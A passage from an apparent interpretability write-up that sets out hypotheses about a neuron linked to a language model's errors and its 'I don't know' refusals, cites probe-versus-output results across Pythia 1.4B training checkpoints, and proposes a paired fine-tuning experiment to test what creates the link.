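|---|---|---|---|
| The neuron exists and fine-tuning wires it up | Predict errors better than substitutes | None | Changes how often the model declines |
| The neuron exists and is already wired up | Predict errors better than substitutes | Changes how often the model declines | Similar or stronger |
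| Fine-tuning creates the neuron | Close to chance | None | Changes how often the model declines |
| The signal is spread over many neurons | Predict errors no better than substitutes | No more than for substitutes | No more than for substitutes |

Pre-training itself can widen the gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model outputs. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked the wrong answers of Pythia 1.4B, a small base model, on a task where the prompt contained the information it needed. Between an early and a late checkpoint, the number of cases where a probe found the right answer but the model gave it a low probability rose from 64 to 147. The researchers chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, so the counts are less directly comparable. A test for H-neurons would need to use the same layers throughout and include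 enough pre-training checkpoints to distinguish an effect of fine-tuning from a trend that had already begun.

Another useful test would be to fine-tune the same base model twice, once with "I don't know" examples and once with ordinary questions and answers in their place. Both versions would learn to follow instructions and use the chat template, but only the first would learn to decline when it lacked an answer. If changing the neuron affected refusals only in the first version, the "I don't know" examples must have created the connection.
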